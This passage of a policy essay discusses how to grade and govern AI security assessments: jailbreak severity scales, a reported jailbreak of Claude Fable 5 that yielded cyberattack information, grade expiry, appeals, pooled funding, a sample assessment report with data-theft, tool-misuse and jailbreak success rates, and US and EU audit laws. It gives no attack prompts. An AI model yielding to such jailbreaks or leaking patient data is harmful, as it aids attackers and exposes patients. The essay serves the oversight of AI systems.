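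The hospital's committee could not use the trees to choose between vendors, though, because the trees rank repairs, not products. Each organisation must also know its own exposure to use them. A tree with four questions and three possible answers to each has 81 paths, and a clinic with one part-time technician may not know which path applies to it. Patients have no tree, so their interests count only through the hospital's answer about harm.

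### A severity scale written by developers

In June 2026, the US government had to decide how to respond to a jailbreak without an agreed way to rate its severity. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, reports that officials heard within days that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Claude Fable 5. The researchers had apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. When Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off all public access. Anthropic called the flaw "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", and its severity was still disputed afterwards.

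When access returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for such jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). An assessor rates each jailbreak on four questions:

1. How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
2. How many different offensive tasks does it work on?
3. How much effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
4. How easily can an attacker find it?

The sum of the four ratings gives a provisional level. If the first rating is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is level 0. Assessors may raise the level, for instance when no repair is likely soon, but may never lower it. This rule makes it harder for a developer to talk down an embarrassing result after scoring, but no harder to push for lower ratings while they are being chosen.

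A jailbreak's level also depends on the date. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak is level 0.

In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own scale, which considers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). The Forum is an industry-supported nonprofit whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). Anthropic developed its draft with industry partners and invited comments by email. In both cases, companies whose models get jailbroken led the work of defining how serious a jailbreak is.

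Those companies have good reasons to take part, since they see many jailbreaks and a scale they reject might go unused. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks will never be fully solved, so organisations need a standard measure of severity to decide which to deal with first. But Anthropic's draft measures what an attacker gains, not what victims lose. An attacker may learn nothing about hacking from a forged letter that extracts a million patient records, so the letter could score zero on the first question and be rated level 0. This is not an error, since the draft is for cyber jailbreaks, but a hospital that used the scale as a general measure would overlook harm to its patients.

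Public bodies could write the scale instead. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal, would have NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies set AI hazard levels and the safeguards for each. They would model the levels on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories and publish them within six months. This would take the drafting away from companies, but all the named drafters are government bodies, so patients would depend on officials to represent them.

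### Rules for running a score

Even a grade based on fairly chosen weights is of little use if it is still displayed years after the product has changed. Suppose a vendor updates its assistant every week, and 1 update in 50 weakens a defence that the test covered. The chance that no update has weakened such a defence is about 77% after three months (0.98^13) and about 35% after a year (0.98^52). For this product, a three-month expiry date makes much more sense than a yearly one, even without accounting for new attacks.

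In addition to the date, Brundage and colleagues would list the assumptions behind each finding, which would lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. If the B grade depends on the assistant being able to write only to clinics on an approved list, the grade would lapse the day the hospital removes the list. A new model or tool would require a full retest, while a small update might need only a shortened version of the earlier test.

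Appeals have to be open to people who think a grade is too high. Suppose 100 grades include 10 that are one step too low and 10 that are one step too high. If only vendors can appeal, they will challenge the low ones. If they win 8 of those 10 cases, 2 grades remain too low and 10 too high. The errors cancelled out on average before the appeals, but now they favour vendors. The scheme could discourage empty complaints from competitors by requiring a reproducible attack or a documented mistake.

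When an assessor withdraws a grade, buyers need to find out quickly. Saparning's certificates are machine-readable, so the hospital's software could check every morning whether the certificate is still valid. Shutting the AI system down automatically when the certificate is withdrawn might leave urgent referral letters unread, so the certificate should state a fallback, such as having a clerk check every message until the retest.

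Reports of flaws and incidents often don't reach the people who need them. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) describes researchers who report nothing, or who tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. It proposes a standard report form, legal wording to protect good-faith research, payments for finding flaws and a coordination centre that passes each report to everyone affected. If the centre also sent reports to assessors, they could suspend a grade as soon as a serious report arrived.

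Paying researchers who find flaws does not compensate patients whose records are stolen. Brundage and colleagues want governments to demand explicit insurance cover for AI risks when buying from frontier companies. The hospital could ask its vendor for the same cover and require that it pay those patients.

Vendors could pay for the assessments through a common pool. A scheme that does 100 assessments a year at €50,000 each needs €5 million a year. If its vendors have combined annual revenue of €10 billion, a levy of 0.05% of revenue would raise that amount. A start-up with revenue of €1 million would pay €500, and a firm with revenue of €1 billion would pay €500,000. Large firms would provide most of the money and might expect most of the seats in the scheme's governance, so its rules should not tie votes to payments.

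A public test facility would let people outside the industry order tests. A start-up could book time, and a patients' group could ask for a test in Hindi that no vendor wants to pay for. The UK's AI Security Institute shows that a public body can run demanding tests of leading models. However, the facility might have long queues and would compete with AI companies for the same scarce testers.

### A sample report

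The following one-page report applies these rules to an invented product. All the names and figures are made up.

| | Larkfield Referral Assistant, version 4.2 |
|---|---|
| Grade | B for letters in English; no grade for letters in Hindi |
| Valid | 1 December 2026 to 1 March 2027 |
| Tested set-up | Opens one patient's record at a time; writes only to clinics on an approved list |
| Tests | 16 to 27 November 2026, with known and new attacks, on a budget of €20,000 |
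| Assessor | Drawn by lot from the scheme's register and paid from the common pool |
| Weights | Data theft 50%, tool misuse 30%, jailbreaks 20%; the panel voted 7 to 2 for these in September |
| Not tested | Poisoned training data, theft of the model, accuracy of summaries |
| Condition | Staff check every message based on a letter in Hindi |
| Lapses early if | The vendor changes the model, or the hospital adds a tool or removes the approved list |
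| Flaws and disputes | One flaw reported, repaired and retested on 24 November; no open appeals |
| Appeals | Open to anyone with evidence; an outside reviewer decides within 14 days |

| Attack | Attempts | Successes | True rate could be as high as (95% confidence) | Highest rate allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft, English letters | 3,000 | 0 | just under 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Tool misuse | 1,000 | 4 | 0.9% | 1% |
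| Jailbreaks | 1,000 | 62 | 7.6% | 10% |
| Data theft, Hindi letters | 300 | 5 | 3.5% | 0.1% (not met) |

The committee could read this in about five minutes. The finance officer would see that the clerk has to stay, at least for letters in Hindi, and the lawyer would see that the B does not cover poisoned data. The percentages in the fourth column are calculated as if the attempts were independent, which they never quite are. The scheme should let the vendor advertise the B only together with its language limit and dates.

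### Laws and bills

Illinois has the first US state law that requires outside audits of leading AI developers. Starting in 2028, developers of the largest models must be audited every year if their annual revenue is above $500 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the similar laws in California and New York require no audits.

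The Illinois law mainly strengthens the power to see evidence. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, though it may impose security and confidentiality rules. The public gets a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of the developer receiving the report. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. But the developer still hires the auditor, as in Gujarat, where this arrangement produced many false reports.

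Developers also keep most of the power to set the test. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) says the audits check whether companies comply "with their own standards", so a developer that promises little can pass more easily than one that promises a lot.

Patients get very little from the Illinois law. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents, but nobody can sue under the law, and only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A theft of the hospital's records would probably not count as a critical safety incident, because the definition mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic damage. The law sets a small precedent for pooled funding by requiring large developers to share the state agency's administrative costs.

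The EU gives more of the power to a public body. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act also lets companies that build on someone else's model complain about its provider, which gives the start-up a way to challenge a much larger firm, although the Commission decides whether to investigate.

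Anthropic has been circulating a draft federal bill in the United States. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic has promised to rewrite that wording. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questioned whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation would create meaningful oversight.

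The lack of a licence would let a university laboratory or a small group that tests in Yoruba start work without paying for accreditation, and the certified auditors in Gujarat show that a licence does not guarantee honesty. But lenient evaluators have less to fear if they have no licence to lose, and a developer could hire whoever asks the fewest questions. A compromise would be an open register that anyone can join, with random back-checks and removal for false reports. The other half of the bill may matter more to the hospital, because stolen patient records are a serious harm but not an imminent catastrophe.

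### Objections to inclusion

The first worry is that a panel would act too slowly. Officials shut down access to Claude Fable 5 "just days after launch", as Barton-Cooper and Gleave write, and a panel that meets four times a year could not have ruled on that jailbreak in time. The panel wouldn't need to rule on individual jailbreaks if it decided only the weights and floors and left the choice of attacks to the assessor. The assessor could also suspend a grade at once and have an outside reviewer confirm or reverse the decision within two weeks. Some delay would remain, because a new kind of attack that appeared in February, for example, would have no weight in the score until the panel next met in May, unless the assessor could set a temporary floor.

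A panel can also be captured, meaning that the companies it is supposed to restrain come to control it. Large developers can send full-time staff to every meeting, while a patients' group may send a volunteer who has taken the afternoon off. Paying the four members who don't represent vendors would help. If each seat takes 200 hours a year at €60 an hour, this costs €48,000, less than 1% of a €5 million pool. Paid members may still not be independent if, for example, their patients' group depends on donations from technology companies, so members should have to disclose such ties.

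Industry support for a rule does not prove capture. AI companies backed the Illinois audit bill, which passed by 110 to 0 and 52 to 5, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). They may have done so because the bill is sensible, because it requires little of them, or because they preferred it to something stricter. A panel whose votes never go against its largest funders would be a better sign of capture, but outsiders can check for this only if the panel publishes its votes.

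The objection about technical quality is partly right. Most patients can't tell a good jailbreak test from a bad one, and a panel that rewrote the prompts by majority vote would probably make them worse. But lay people can improve a test where they know something the engineers don't, as Tattle's work on Hindi prompts suggests. They are also as entitled as anyone to decide how much a stolen medical record matters.

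Lay members could still set a floor that no test can verify. A patients' representative might reasonably demand that data theft never succeed, but no number of tests can prove a failure rate of zero. Verifying a floor of 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure, and a floor of 0.01% takes about 30,000. At €2 an attempt, testing each product would cost about €6,000 for the first floor and €60,000 for the second. If the assessor presents these costs before the vote, lay members can decide whether the stricter floor is worth the money.
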